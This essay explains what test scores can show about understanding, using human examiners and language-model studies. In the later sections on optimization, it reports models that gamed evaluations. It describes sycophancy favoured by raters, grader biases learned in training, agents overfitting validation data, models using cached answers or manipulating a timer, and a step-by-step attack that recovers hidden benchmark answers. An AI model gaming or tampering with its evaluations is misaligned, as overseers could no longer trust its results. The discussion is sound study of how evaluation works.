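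An examiner with an ideal sample of questions can learn how a candidate would do on other questions of the same kind, but she needs further evidence to establish whether the candidate understands anything. Kane (1990) argues in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation* that the evidence an examiner needs depends on how she interprets a score, so a test isn't valid or invalid in itself. A good mark on pendulum problems may be strong evidence that a student will pass next week's test but poor evidence that she could get a clock to keep time.

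Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt this approach to machine learning. They represent a valid inference as a measurement plus assumptions that together imply a conclusion, and they separate steps that people tend to treat as one. An examiner testing a student on pendulums might generalize from the student's answers to all the textbook problems the questions were taken from, then extrapolate to pendulums in a workshop, and finally conclude that the student understands pendulums. Random sampling supports only the generalization. To support the extrapolation, the examiner could watch some students in a workshop and check whether their marks predicted how well they did. The conclusion about understanding needs an argument about what understanding is, so she would have to choose between the accounts of Hills, Grimm and de Regt. Following Kane, Freiesleben and Zezulka compare the steps to the spans of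 a bridge, which no one can cross if one span fails.

The inference from a test score to an ability can fail because of the scoring rule. In the ImageNet competition, a program could name five things in each photograph, and it scored a point if one of them matched the label. For a picture of a miniature schnauzer, a program that answered "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" would get full marks, while one that named only two other breeds of schnauzer would get none. One could estimate both programs' scores very precisely without learning which was better at recognizing what is in a photograph.

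### Questions that only someone who understands gets right

A good teacher can often tell after two or three questions whether a pupil has understood a concept. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why. People could misunderstand a concept in endless ways, but they actually do so in only a few. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one example is enough to reveal the mistake.

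"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" treats a concept as a way of sorting cases. An *interpretation* is a function that gives each case a 1 if it counts as an instance of the concept and a 0 if it doesn't, and exactly one interpretation is correct. A *keystone set* is a smallest possible set of cases such that any human interpretation that is right about all of them is right about every case.

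Suppose a teacher wants to test whether pupils understand that a prime is a whole number with exactly two divisors, 1 and itself. Assume that every pupil either understands this or has one of three misunderstandings: that the primes are the odd numbers, that 1 is also a prime, or that 2 isn't a prime because it is even. The teacher asks which of four numbers are prime.

| Interpretation | 1 | 2 | 7 | 9 |
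|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Primes are the odd numbers | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 1 is also a prime | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2 is not a prime | No | No | Yes | No |

A teacher learns nothing by asking whether 7 is prime, because every pupil gets it right. Asking about 9 identifies only the pupils who confuse primes with odd numbers. But a pupil who is right about both 1 and 2 must have the correct interpretation, so 1 and 2 form a keystone set. The teacher can therefore use two questions to determine how that pupil will classify infinitely many numbers, without choosing any numbers at random.

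Now suppose another pupil calls 2, 3 and 5 prime, along with every other number above 1 that none of them divides. She gets all four questions right but would also call 49, 77 and 91 prime. The teacher could add a question about 49. But a pupil who also tried dividing by 7 would get that right and be wrong about 121, and one who tried 11 as well would be wrong about 169. However many questions the teacher asks, some wrong rule of this kind agrees with the correct one on all of them. If all these rules are possible, no finite set of questions is a keystone set.

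When a language model gets a keystone set right and still has the wrong interpretation, Mancoridis and colleagues call its understanding *potemkin*, after the fake villages of Russian legend. They conclude that exams designed for people are valid for language models if the models can misunderstand in the same ways as people. Strictly, it would be enough for every misunderstanding a model could have to be one that people could have too.

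### The Potemkin experiment

To find out whether models do go wrong in other ways, Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven of them on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as analogy, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL. They used the definition of each concept as the keystone, because they would trust that a person who could define a haiku knew what one was.

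The models defined the concepts correctly 94 per cent of the time. They then had to say whether something was an example of the concept, produce an example that met certain constraints, and edit a text so that it became an example or stopped being one. These are the percentages they got wrong for concepts they had defined correctly.

| Task | All models | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
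| Classify | 28 | 24 (DeepSeek-R1) | 33 (Qwen2-VL) |
| Generate | 40 | 23 (Claude 3.5) | 62 (Qwen2-VL) |
| Edit | 40 | 29 (Claude 3.5) | 52 (DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL) |

In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that an ABAB rhyme scheme rhymes alternate lines. But when asked to fill in a missing word in such a poem, it gave one that didn't rhyme. It was then asked about the result and correctly answered that the words didn't rhyme.

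A definition is a rather easy keystone, and Mancoridis and colleagues tested a harder one. They looked only at cases in which a model had both defined a concept and classified several examples correctly, and counted how often it then classified ten more correctly. Requiring more correct answers beforehand improved the results only modestly.

They also checked for inconsistency by having each model produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asking it separately which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32 per cent of cases, but o3-mini, one of two models added for this test, did so in fewer than 2 per cent. A test-taker that contradicts itself doesn't quite have an interpretation in the formal sense, because an interpretation gives each case one answer.

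In a last experiment, each model answered a question from a standard multiple-choice exam, made up five related questions, answered them, and graded its own answers. Claude correctly answered that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, but did not accept this answer when grading it. Across all the models, the grade differed from the expected one 31 per cent of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, because it misses cases where a model accepts its own wrong answer. They also count it as misunderstanding when a model rejects a correct answer, which would be a harsh standard for a person. Hills allows that someone who understands may fail on a particular occasion, and a tired accountant who marks a correct sum wrong still understands addition.

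One of several objections in *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is about how Mancoridis and colleagues presented their error rates. They doubled the rate for classification, so that guessing would score 1 instead of 0.5, and reported 0.55 where the table above has 28 per cent. The post calls this misleading and halves all the figures, including those for generating and editing. But the researchers mention doubling only the classification rate in that table, so the post's 20 per cent for the other two tasks is probably too low.

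The post's main objection is more serious. Students memorize definitions too, and Mancoridis and colleagues had no human comparison group and no way to prove that a definition is a keystone for people. This seems right, since the boy whose house burned down could repeat the cause of the fire without understanding it, and Newman's daughter could have done the same with how a wing works. The researchers answer a related worry with examples of failures that people who understood the concept wouldn't make, but the relevant comparison is with people who can give the definition, some of whom don't understand it. Without testing them, we can't tell how much of the gap is peculiar to machines. The post's writer doubts that people would go wrong as often as 20 to 30 per cent of the time, and accepts the results as some evidence that language models generalize badly.

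The experiment shows that, for these seven models, a correct definition of a concept was a poor sign that the model could use it. It gives weaker support to the claim that no human would show the same pattern. The formal argument doesn't depend on the experiment's figures, since it concerns only what an examiner must assume when she relies on a few questions.

Later work on newer models has found related gaps on different tasks. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compares how well models judge whether an answer is acceptable with how well they list all the acceptable answers. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, GPT-5.1 was 26 percentage points better at judging than at listing on one kind of problem, and Claude Opus was 8 points better. On numerical problems the gaps were 4 and 14 points respectively, and both models had large gaps on code. In another condition, GPT-5.1's gap on the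 first kind of problem fell below 1 point, so such weaknesses may depend partly on how a model is run.

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) tests models on stories in which a character believes or knows something. On one benchmark, a Llama model identified the character's state of mind 99.4 per cent of the time, but answered only 27.5 per cent of questions correctly when it had to use this to predict or judge what the character did. On a second benchmark the gaps were at most 8.5 points, and on a third a Qwen model did better at one of the harder tasks than at the basic one. In *Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro still failed at tasks in the computer game Minecraft 36 to 41 per cent of the time after receiving hints and further help. This is a looser parallel, because one can know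 a rule well and still be bad at building things with it. We can't tell from any of these results how a current model would do on the original 32 concepts.

### What the examiner has to know beforehand

The pupils with their prime numbers show that random testing assumes mistakes are frequent enough to turn up, while targeted testing assumes the teacher can anticipate them. The pupil who thinks 1 is a prime makes only that one mistake. An examiner who picks numbers between 1 and 100 at random will need about 300 questions to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it, but a teacher who knows the mistake is common needs only one. The pupil who divides only by 2, 3 and 5 passes the teacher's two questions every time. But she is wrong about three numbers in a hundred, so about 100 random questions would probably catch her, even if nobody had ever thought of her mistake.

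Random questions protect the examiner from misunderstandings she hasn't imagined, but only within the domain she has chosen. This pupil is wrong about 14 per cent of the time on numbers between 1 and 10,000, but gets every number below 49 right. If the examiner had picked only numbers below 49, asking ten thousand questions would have made her more confident without revealing the pupil's error. She could not have learned from those answers that she ought to try larger numbers.

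The teacher can't check her list of misunderstandings with her two questions either. The list comes from years of marking homework, and it may not hold for a pupil from another school or for a machine. Shieber's argument that a machine couldn't store every conversation also excludes some test-takers, using a premise from physics. In each case the examiner can conclude more than the answers alone support because she already knows something about the questions or about whoever is answering.

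It would be sensible to use both methods and to spend some effort checking what they assume. A teacher could ask whether 1 and 2 are prime, add some random numbers, including a few much larger than those in the textbook, and ask pupils how they decided. She might then learn that some pupils only try dividing by 2, 3 and 5, and add 49 to next year's questions. This works only if the pupils haven't seen the questions. A pupil who knew that the teacher would ask about 1 and 2 could pass by memorizing two answers, whatever she thought about the other numbers.

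## What changes when the test-taker is optimized to pass the test

A pupil who memorizes the answers for 1 and 2 has found the easiest way to pass a test on prime numbers. An optimizer, such as a tutor paid by results or a program that trains a model, also tends to arrive at easy ways to pass, whether or not anybody means to cheat. The easiest way depends on what information about the questions is available to the optimizer beforehand.

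| Test | Cheapest way to a high score | What a high score then shows |
|---|---|---|
| Published fixed test | Store the answers | A good memory |
| Secret fixed test, scored once | Prepare for questions of that kind | Success on questions of that kind |
| Secret fixed test, scored many times | Work out the answers from the scores | Less with every score reported |
| Fresh test from a known generator | Learn whatever its questions have in common | Success on that generator's questions |
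| Free questioning by an examiner | Learn the subject, or learn what pleases her | One or the other |

### Published and secret tests

Suppose an examiner publishes 100 yes/no questions about pendulums, with answers. A student who knows nothing about pendulums memorizes the list and scores 100 per cent on the test. She has to guess on every other question, so if the domain contains 10,000 questions, she gets on average 100 + 4,950 of them right, or 50.5 per cent. In an unlimited domain the figure is 50 per cent. The rule of 3/*n* would have put her error rate below about 3 per cent. The rule fails here because it applies only when a candidate's answers don't depend on which questions the examiner picked. A hundred new questions would expose her ignorance, since the chance of guessing 65 or more correctly is less than 1 in 500.

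Keeping the questions secret makes the assumption true again. If the examiner picked them at random and the student sees them only once, the limit holds no matter how hard her tutor drilled her. The tutor's best plan is then to make her better at that kind of question in general.

Keeping the test secret doesn't help if people report only the best of many results. If 1,000 students guess their way through 100 yes/no questions, the best of them will probably get about 66 right. Statisticians can allow for this if they know how many candidates there were and none of the candidates saw any scores while preparing. About 2,100 questions are enough to keep all 1,000 scores within 5 percentage points of their true values, with 95 per cent confidence, and about 3,500 are enough for a million scores.

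A secret test can also be too similar to a published one. The ARC puzzles, which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019, show a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The organizers of a competition based on them keep some puzzles private. They argue in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) that a model can overfit even private puzzles if it has trained enough on public ones that closely resemble them. They think this has happened with the first two versions of ARC, though they can't tell whether anyone intended it. As evidence, they report that a model used ARC's colour scheme in its reasoning although their instructions mentioned neither ARC nor colours. Such overfitting matters because the organizers wanted to know how the model copes with unfamiliar puzzles, not only how well it solves puzzles like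 these.

### How scores reveal hidden answers

Now suppose the examiner keeps the answers to her 100 questions secret, but lets a student hand in any number of answer sheets and reports the score each time. The student hands in a sheet, changes the first answer, and hands it in again. If the score goes up, the new answer is right, and if it goes down, the old one was. After doing this for 99 questions, the student can work out the last answer from the score of the original sheet. The 101st sheet will then be perfect, even if the student has read none of the questions.

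Rounding the scores would spoil this trick. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that survives some rounding and, on a long test, gains more from the first few hundred sheets:

1. Fill in many sheets at random.
2. Look at their scores and throw away every sheet that scored below half.
3. Answer each question the way most of the remaining sheets do.

A random sheet for 100 questions usually gets a few more or a few fewer than 50 right. The surviving sheets average nearly 54, so each is slightly more likely to be right than wrong on any given question. A majority vote adds up these slight advantages. If the examiner reports exact scores, 100 random sheets are enough to get about 70 questions right, and 400 are enough for about 86. On new questions, the same method of answering would still get half wrong.

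Blum and Hardt prove that with *k* sheets and *n* questions, the advantage over guessing grows at least in proportion to √(*k*/*n*). They simulated the attack on a competition like those run by Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate prediction program. The public scores were based on 4,000 of the 12,000 hidden labels. The final submission did much better than chance on those 4,000 but no better than chance on the other 8,000, because those labels had not affected the scores.

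The same thing can happen to a researcher who isn't attacking anything. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) generated 20,000 simulated cases, each with 10,000 random measurements and a random label. They set half aside as a *holdout* for checking predictions. A simulated analyst then chose 500 measurements that seemed to go with the label in both halves and combined them into a prediction. No method can predict a random label more than half the time, but this one appeared right more than 63 per cent of the time on the holdout. The analyst had already used the holdout to choose the measurements, so it could no longer provide an independent check.

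Requests for a score are *adaptive* if later ones depend on the results of earlier ones. How many requests an examiner can answer using a test of *n* questions before the scores become unreliable depends mainly on whether the requests are adaptive and on how the examiner replies. The figures below are orders of magnitude, and the actual numbers depend on how accurate the scores have to be.

| Requests and replies | How many the test can bear |
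|---|---|
| All chosen in advance, exact scores | Exponentially many in *n* |
| Adaptive, exact scores | About *n* |
| Adaptive, scores from the best efficient methods | About *n*² |
| Adaptive, a score from the holdout only when something looks wrong | Exponentially many, if at most about *n*² look wrong |

On a test of 10,000 questions, a single honest score is usually accurate to within a percentage point, but about 500 random answer sheets are enough to inflate it by 5 points. Dwork and colleagues report that other researchers have shown a limit on preventing this. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can accurately answer many more than *n*² adaptive requests about a test of *n* questions if they come from a hostile person who knows the true distribution of cases.

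Dwork and colleagues get round that limit with a method called Thresholdout, which has access to both the training cases and the holdout. If a prediction does about equally well on both, the method reports only its result on the training cases, which the analyst already knew. If the results differ too much, it reports the holdout result with random noise added. After a fixed number of these holdout reports, it stops giving results. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout kept the analyst from being misled. In another experiment, where 20 of the measurements were actually related to the label, she still found a good prediction.

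Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, reports a new score only when a submission clearly beats the participant's previous best, and otherwise repeats the old score. Most random sheets therefore reveal almost nothing, and the error grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions rather than its square root. A participant can weaken this protection by opening more accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of questions needed to guarantee a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

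The Ladder also works less well when understanding is scored on several criteria, because who does best can depend on how the criteria are weighted. Ana does best on the pendulum test if calculations count most, and Ben does best if explanations do, so an examiner who reports both scores reveals more than one who reports an average. Allouah and Duchi (2026) prove in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that with a fixed number of criteria, the test size needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, *k*. But once the number of criteria reaches roughly log *k*, the size needed grows with √*k*, as it does when the examiner has to score every submission accurately.

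Allouah and Duchi also tried an attack on past results from four language-model benchmarks. Each submission was a random rule for choosing which of two models should answer each question. They compared two kinds of feedback. The first reported a submission's average score only if it set a new record. The second reported its score on each task, unless an earlier submission had matched or beaten it on every task. On average, the attack produced a submission that ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 49 per cent of trials with the first kind of feedback and 95 per cent with the second. The attack used between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions, far more than most developers would make.

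In practice, repeated scoring seems to do less harm than the theory allows. Allouah and Duchi cite a study of more than a hundred Kaggle competitions that found little serious overfitting. One reason, Blum and Hardt suggest, is that researchers who pay attention only to clear improvements are in effect already using the Ladder. Another, according to *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026), is that different models often make very similar predictions, so their scores provide less information to exploit. But four years of ARC competitions involved about 10,000 scorings, and *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) reports that ARC's creators suspect this has led to overfitting.

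Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, offer the further explanation that successful strategies are usually simple. They had AI agents build models for eight tasks and check their progress on a validation set, which served as the repeatedly scored test. They then compressed each agent's strategy into a note of at most 32 or 64 tokens (words or parts of words) and gave it to a new agent that had never seen the validation set. With only 32 tokens, the new agents largely reproduced the original results. A note that short can hold an instruction like "use this kind of network and this batch size", but not thousands of hidden answers.

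Bertran and colleagues also gave agents direct access to the validation data and told them to maximize their score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10 per cent better than the result on data kept in reserve. Fresh agents working from short notes couldn't reproduce these false gains. These results are good evidence both that the usual kind of research does little harm to a test and that optimizing only for the score can ruin it.

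### Buying skill from a generator

An examiner who writes a new test for each candidate avoids all this leakage. But if she uses a *generator*, a procedure that produces questions, an optimizer with a copy of it can train on any number of similar questions.

Suppose the generator produces questions about the period of a pendulum between 1 and 10 metres long. A machine with no formula stores the period for every length in steps of a centimetre, 901 entries, and answers with the period for the nearest stored length. It will be right to within a hundredth of a second on every question the generator can produce, including ones nobody has asked before. If someone asks about a 40-metre string, the machine will give the answer for 10 metres, 6.3 seconds, instead of the correct 12.7. Storing the period for every millimetre would make its answers between 1 and 10 metres slightly more accurate but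 wouldn't change its answer for 40 metres.

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) uses a similar table to argue that anyone can "buy" skill at a known task. Developers can keep adding training data, if they can generate unlimited examples of the task, or they can build the knowledge in by hand, as the programmers of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue did. Neither method makes the system any better at tasks its developers didn't have in mind.

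Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have used a general ability to learn it. Chollet points out that the same inference fails for a program, though people once thought a machine would need planning, learning and general reasoning to play chess well. If an engineer solves one kind of IQ test question and writes the solution as a program, the program can answer such questions, but only the engineer has shown any intelligence. Chollet therefore wants tests to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew and how much practice it had.

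*Out-of-Distribution Generalization in the ARC-AGI Domain* (2025) extends the argument to the case of unlimited computing power. Someone could then list every program in a language for describing puzzles, train a network on all of them, and so solve any puzzle the language can express.

Chollet accepts that skill at a task is the right thing to measure if one only wants the task done. His argument is about intelligence and only partly applies to understanding, since a student can understand pendulums without being quick to learn chess. But a question about a longer string is still a question about pendulums, and an examiner who used only the generator's questions would not discover that the machine gets it wrong. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) agrees with Chollet that data can inflate performance, but doubts that intelligence is just the ability to acquire skills efficiently.

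Chollet's 2019 comparison of the neural networks of the time to tables that look up the nearest case has dated. *ARC Prize 2025* credits recent reasoning systems with real progress and some ability to adapt to tasks slightly beyond what they know. Chollet's main point doesn't depend on the comparison, because a good score on a known task wouldn't show whether the system had adapted or looked up the nearest case.

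ARC's designers responded by making the third version's private tasks deliberately different from its public ones. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the public set as a demonstration of the format that leaves out some of what the private set contains. Developers can still optimize a model on the public tasks, but those tasks reveal much less about the private ones. Some of the private tasks go to models that run on their developers' computers, and the designers acknowledge a small risk that these tasks will leak.

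### When learning the subject is the cheapest way

Optimization looks less harmful as the questions become broader. For the dependence map with 20 variables, 80 rows of rules can replace 3.5 billion stored answers. A candidate who memorized answers to yes/no questions about the map and guessed the rest would need to store 2.8 billion answers to score 90 per cent, so a tutor who cared only about marks would teach the rules.

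The best case for optimists is that optimizing for the test produces the ability it is meant to measure. Optimization tends to find the easiest way to a high score, and if the questions are fresh and varied enough, acquiring the ability may be easier than imitating it. The small network that learned to add on a clock with 113 hours went from memorizing sums to using a general method. Free questioning makes it even harder to rely on stored answers, because an examiner can base each question on the last answer. Shieber's calculation suggests that no machine could store replies to everything she might say. For Hills, an ability acquired only for the sake of a mark still counts.

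So far the comparison has been between rules and stored answers, but a candidate may be able to pass with something simpler than either. Suppose a generator produces questions about heating a house by taking a normal winter evening, switching off one of the six variables, and asking whether the bedroom would be warm. The bedroom gets cold in every case except when someone cools the flue, so a candidate can get full marks by answering "cold" unless the question mentions the flue. More questions from this generator won't reveal the shortcut, because it works for all of them. She would wrongly answer "cold" if the examiner turned the thermostat down and had someone blow warm air through the ducts with a separate heater.

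Human question-writers have habits too, though they are usually harder to describe than a generator's. Asking several people with different backgrounds to write questions would help, as long as they don't copy one another. The examiner could also ask questions without a script and follow up any answer that comes too easily. For example, if the test-taker answers "the bedroom would be cold", she could ask what would warm it again.

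Free questioning has a different weakness, because someone has to judge the answers. Suppose a grader accepts all correct answers, 2 per cent of ordinary wrong answers, and 60 per cent of wrong answers that are long and confident. A candidate who gives ordinary wrong answers 30 per cent of the time scores 70.6 per cent. If training makes all her wrong answers long and confident, she scores 88 per cent without getting any more answers right. The grader's error rate before the training therefore does not predict the error rate afterwards, because the training selects for mistakes the grader misses.

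*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that models trained on another model's judgments may learn the judge's biases, such as a preference for long answers. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, explain sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, in the same way. If raters can't reliably tell an unwelcome truth from a pleasant error, training will favour the error. An examiner can reduce the problem by asking for checkable predictions and using graders who played no part in the training.

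Sometimes the easiest way to pass a test is to bypass its questions. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) distinguishes tampering with the software that runs a test from exploiting its questions or grader, and cites reports by the testing organization METR of models that used cached answers or manipulated a timer. Broader questions would not prevent this tampering, though better security might.

### Can a score be safe to raise?

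Shortcuts and pleasing answers can raise a score without improving understanding, or even while reducing it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, study when raising an imperfect measure, or *proxy*, can never worsen performance on the true goal, and they call such a proxy *unhackable*. A proxy is hackable if it ranks one way of behaving above another while the true goal ranks them in the opposite order.

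In one of their examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values the three equally. A proxy that gives one point each for the attic and bedroom and none for the kitchen is unhackable, because a higher score always means at least as many clean rooms. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because a robot that cleans just the attic outscores one that cleans the other two rooms. Roughly, a proxy can safely leave things out if together they matter no more than any single thing it includes.

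Very few tests meet that standard. Suppose 1,000 questions matter equally and a test contains 100 of them. Together, the 900 omitted questions matter far more than any one the examiner asks. A student who initially gets 80 per cent right on both the test and the omitted questions might, after drilling, get all 100 test questions right but only 75 per cent of the others, because she has stopped thinking about them. Her test score rises by 20 points, but her score on all 1,000 questions falls from 80 to 77.5 per cent.

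Skalse and colleagues prove a stronger result about *policies*, rules that set how likely an agent is to take each action in each situation. Suppose the available policies include every small variation on some policy. Then a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the available policies exactly as the true goal does, or if either the proxy or the true goal rates them all equally. This is because both are weighted sums of how often the agent takes each action in each situation. They are like two slopes over the same ground. Unless uphill is the same direction on both, some step goes up on one and down on the other. Considering only policies that already score well doesn't avoid the problem, because those policies have small variations too.

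The proof also assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and a reward at each step that depends only on the current situation and action. A test can meet these conditions if each question is a situation and each possible answer is an action. The 729 settings of the heating map would meet them, but an open-ended domain like Hills's would not. The true goal must also be a weighted sum of correct answers. Ylikoski's rough measure of understanding could take that form, but the theorem doesn't apply directly if understanding is an inner state or requires a minimum of each of six abilities.

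The condition about small variations is the hardest to accept here. It implies that a test-taker could get slightly better or worse at any one question and stay the same on the rest. That can happen when she memorizes an answer, but a student who learns why a pendulum's period doesn't depend on its mass improves on dozens of questions at once. Skalse and colleagues prove that if only finitely many policies are available, and at least two of them differ in behaviour, there is always some unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true goal. This gives some reason for optimism, but it doesn't show that any particular examiner's test is such a proxy.

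They add that a hackable proxy won't necessarily lead to hacking, and that their definition is arguably too strict. One problem with a written test is that Julie, who knows right from wrong but explains herself badly, scores below a glib philosopher who understands less. Optimizing for high scores may never produce anyone like Julie. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition that *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls less strict. Under this definition, the proxy correlates with the true goal under some ordinary policy, and reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy makes the agent do worse on the true goal than that policy did.

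Neither definition quite captures the examiner's problem. The student who memorized 100 answers about pendulums has not hacked the test by the definition in *Correlated Proxies*, because she got no worse at anything and her result on the domain even rose by half a percentage point. But her test score rose by 50 points, so it greatly overstates what she can do.

Wang and Huang argue that harm is the normal result too, at least compared with an ideal use of the same effort. In their model, work has several dimensions of quality, the evaluation covers only some of them, and the agent divides limited effort among them all. They prove that an agent who responds to the evaluation will put too little effort into the dimensions it doesn't cover. Suppose a student has ten hours to study calculations and explanations, which are equally valuable, and the benefit of each grows as the square root of the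 time she spends on it. She should spend five hours on each. If the exam covers only calculations, and she cares half about her marks and half about the subject, she will spend eight hours on calculations and two on explanations.

This result depends on the model's assumption that effort on explanations improves only explanations. Optimists reject this assumption. If understanding why a formula works also helped the student choose the right formula in the exam, she might spend more time on explanations even if she cared only about marks. Whether an examiner can write questions that reward such effort depends on the subject and on how well the examiner knows it.

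### What training adds on each reading

Suppose a tutor teaches a student one test answer, that a pendulum's period doubles when its string is four times as long. If understanding pendulums consists of being able to answer questions about them, as the ability reading holds, the student now understands them very slightly better. So does a student who memorizes the answers to 100 test questions, but her score makes her progress look a hundred times greater than it is, because those questions are no longer a fair sample of what she can do. Fresh questions from across the domain would correct this.

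An ability theorist can deny that a candidate who memorizes an answer has made any progress in understanding. Hills requires a person to be able to deal with similar cases, and a memorized answer doesn't help with those. A tourist who has learned one sentence of Italian can say it perfectly and still be unable to make up another. But if a candidate were trained until she could answer every question in the domain, anyone who simply counts correct answers would have to say that she understood the domain completely, even if she had stored every answer like Block's machine.

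On the state reading, the tutor may have improved the student's answers without changing the underlying state. But practice can also change the state. After enough questions about strings of different lengths, the student may notice the pattern and begin to see why it holds. The same drilling could therefore lead one student to understand while another only learns to imitate understanding.

Optimizing for a test makes imitations of understanding more common. Suppose half of a class of 100 understand pendulums and all of them pass the test, while only 2 per cent of the others pass. Then 50 of the 51 who pass understand pendulums. If a tutor finds a trick that lets 60 per cent of the others pass, only 50 of the 80 who pass understand pendulums. Each passing student's answers may look the same as before, but they are much weaker evidence of the underlying state. On the state reading, fresh questions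 solve this only if the trick doesn't work on them.

Chollet's example of the engineer suggests that the relevant state might not be in the test-taker. A program that answers IQ questions may owe its success to someone who thought them through beforehand, much as the boy with the earpiece owed his to the fire chief. But the engineer finishes helping before the test begins, so checking for help during the test would not reveal the engineer's contribution.

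An examiner may learn more by looking inside a trained model than by testing it, but only if nobody has optimized the model to pass the inspection. A developer who kept adjusting a model until researchers found the mechanism they were looking for would be using their findings as another score to optimize. The researchers could protect their methods as examiners protect test questions, by keeping some methods out of training and not reporting every result.

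## What tests of language models have shown

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, which may include published tests and their answers. They then train it further on tasks that a person or a computer can score. A good test result could therefore come from an ability, from stored answers, or from both, and researchers have tried several ways to tell these apart.

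### Arithmetic in base 9

One way to test whether a model can do more than recall answers is to alter a familiar task so that stored answers no longer fit. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) did this with 11 tasks, changing the rules but keeping the general method of solution. In one task, models added two-digit numbers in base 9. Base 9 has no digit 9, so nine is written 10, and a column carries when it reaches nine instead of ten. In ordinary arithmetic, 45 + 36 = 81. In base 9, 5 + 6 makes one nine with 2 left over, so the 1 is carried and the answer is 82. Remembering that 45 + 36 = 81 gives the wrong answer here, but someone who understands carrying only has to change when to carry.

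A model could also answer incorrectly because it had not followed the instruction to use base 9. Wu and colleagues therefore added a check that asked which number comes after a given one. In base 9, for example, 20 comes after 18. These are the percentages of questions that GPT-4, the strongest of the four models they tested, answered correctly.

| Base | Check | Addition | Addition, thinking step by step | The same, after 16 worked examples |
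|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98 | 82 | 60 | 99.9 |
| 9 | 90 | 23 | 39 | 88 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 99.9 |
| 11 | 91 | 38 | 57 | 87 |
| 16 | 100 | 63 | 74 | 89 |

GPT-4 could usually count in base 9, so misreading the instruction can't explain most of its wrong sums. It also did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers often use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to 10 but rarer. A general method of carrying should work about equally well in all four bases. The results suggest that GPT-4's accuracy depended partly on how often sums of each kind appeared in its training data.

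Some other tasks gave a similar result. GPT-4 correctly judged whether a four-move chess opening was legal 88 per cent of the time. When the knights and bishops swapped starting places, its accuracy fell to 54 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, although it reliably identified where the pieces now stood. Its accuracy fell much less on logic problems when the premises contradicted common sense, from 99 to 83 per cent.

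Wu and colleagues admit that an altered task may be harder than the original. Base 11, for instance, has an extra digit to keep track of. They suppose that people would cope if they had enough time, but they didn't test this. The comparison could also overestimate the models' ability, since nobody knows how much base-9 arithmetic was in their training text.

For an ability theorist, the last column of the table matters most. There are 5,184 possible sums of two two-digit numbers in base 9, and 16 examples can give the answers to only a few of them, so GPT-4 must already have had most of what it needed. Either the examples taught it the rest or they removed something that had been masking the ability. Hills requires a person to handle similar cases. GPT-4 could handle most of these after some help, but it still got 12 per cent wrong, whereas it rarely made mistakes in base 10. Wu and colleagues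 say that reasoning and reciting can exist together, and they found that models that did better on the ordinary tasks mostly did better on the altered ones too. The figures are now three years old and don't indicate how well a current model would add in base 9, but they do show that a perfect score on the usual version of a task can badly overstate the range of an ability.

### The same questions about invented things

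A good check for memorized answers includes both changing a question's meaning and rewording the question without changing its meaning. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) describes the second step. Suppose a student has memorized that a pendulum's period doubles when its string becomes four times as long. If the examiner changes "four" to "nine", the correct answer is "triples", but the student may still say "doubles". If the examiner keeps "four" but rewords the sentence, the student may not recognize the question. Someone who works out the answer should change it in the first case and keep it in the second. The check would not expose a student who had learned only the formula, because she would pass both parts.

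In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) applied the idea of altered questions to newer models. They took the introductions to 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, such as the Apollo programme, and wrote 12 questions about each. They then made ten versions of every article with invented names, dates and numbers, using rules to keep each version coherent. For example, if an article mentioned 14 casualties, 9 injured and 5 dead, the new numbers also had to add up. The models were given the text of each article, original or altered, so they didn't need to remember anything about the subject.

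Every real question had invented counterparts with the same structure, which improves on some earlier work. Tighidet and colleagues criticize a previous benchmark for asking different questions about real and invented subjects, because the differences between the questions could have caused the whole difference in scores.

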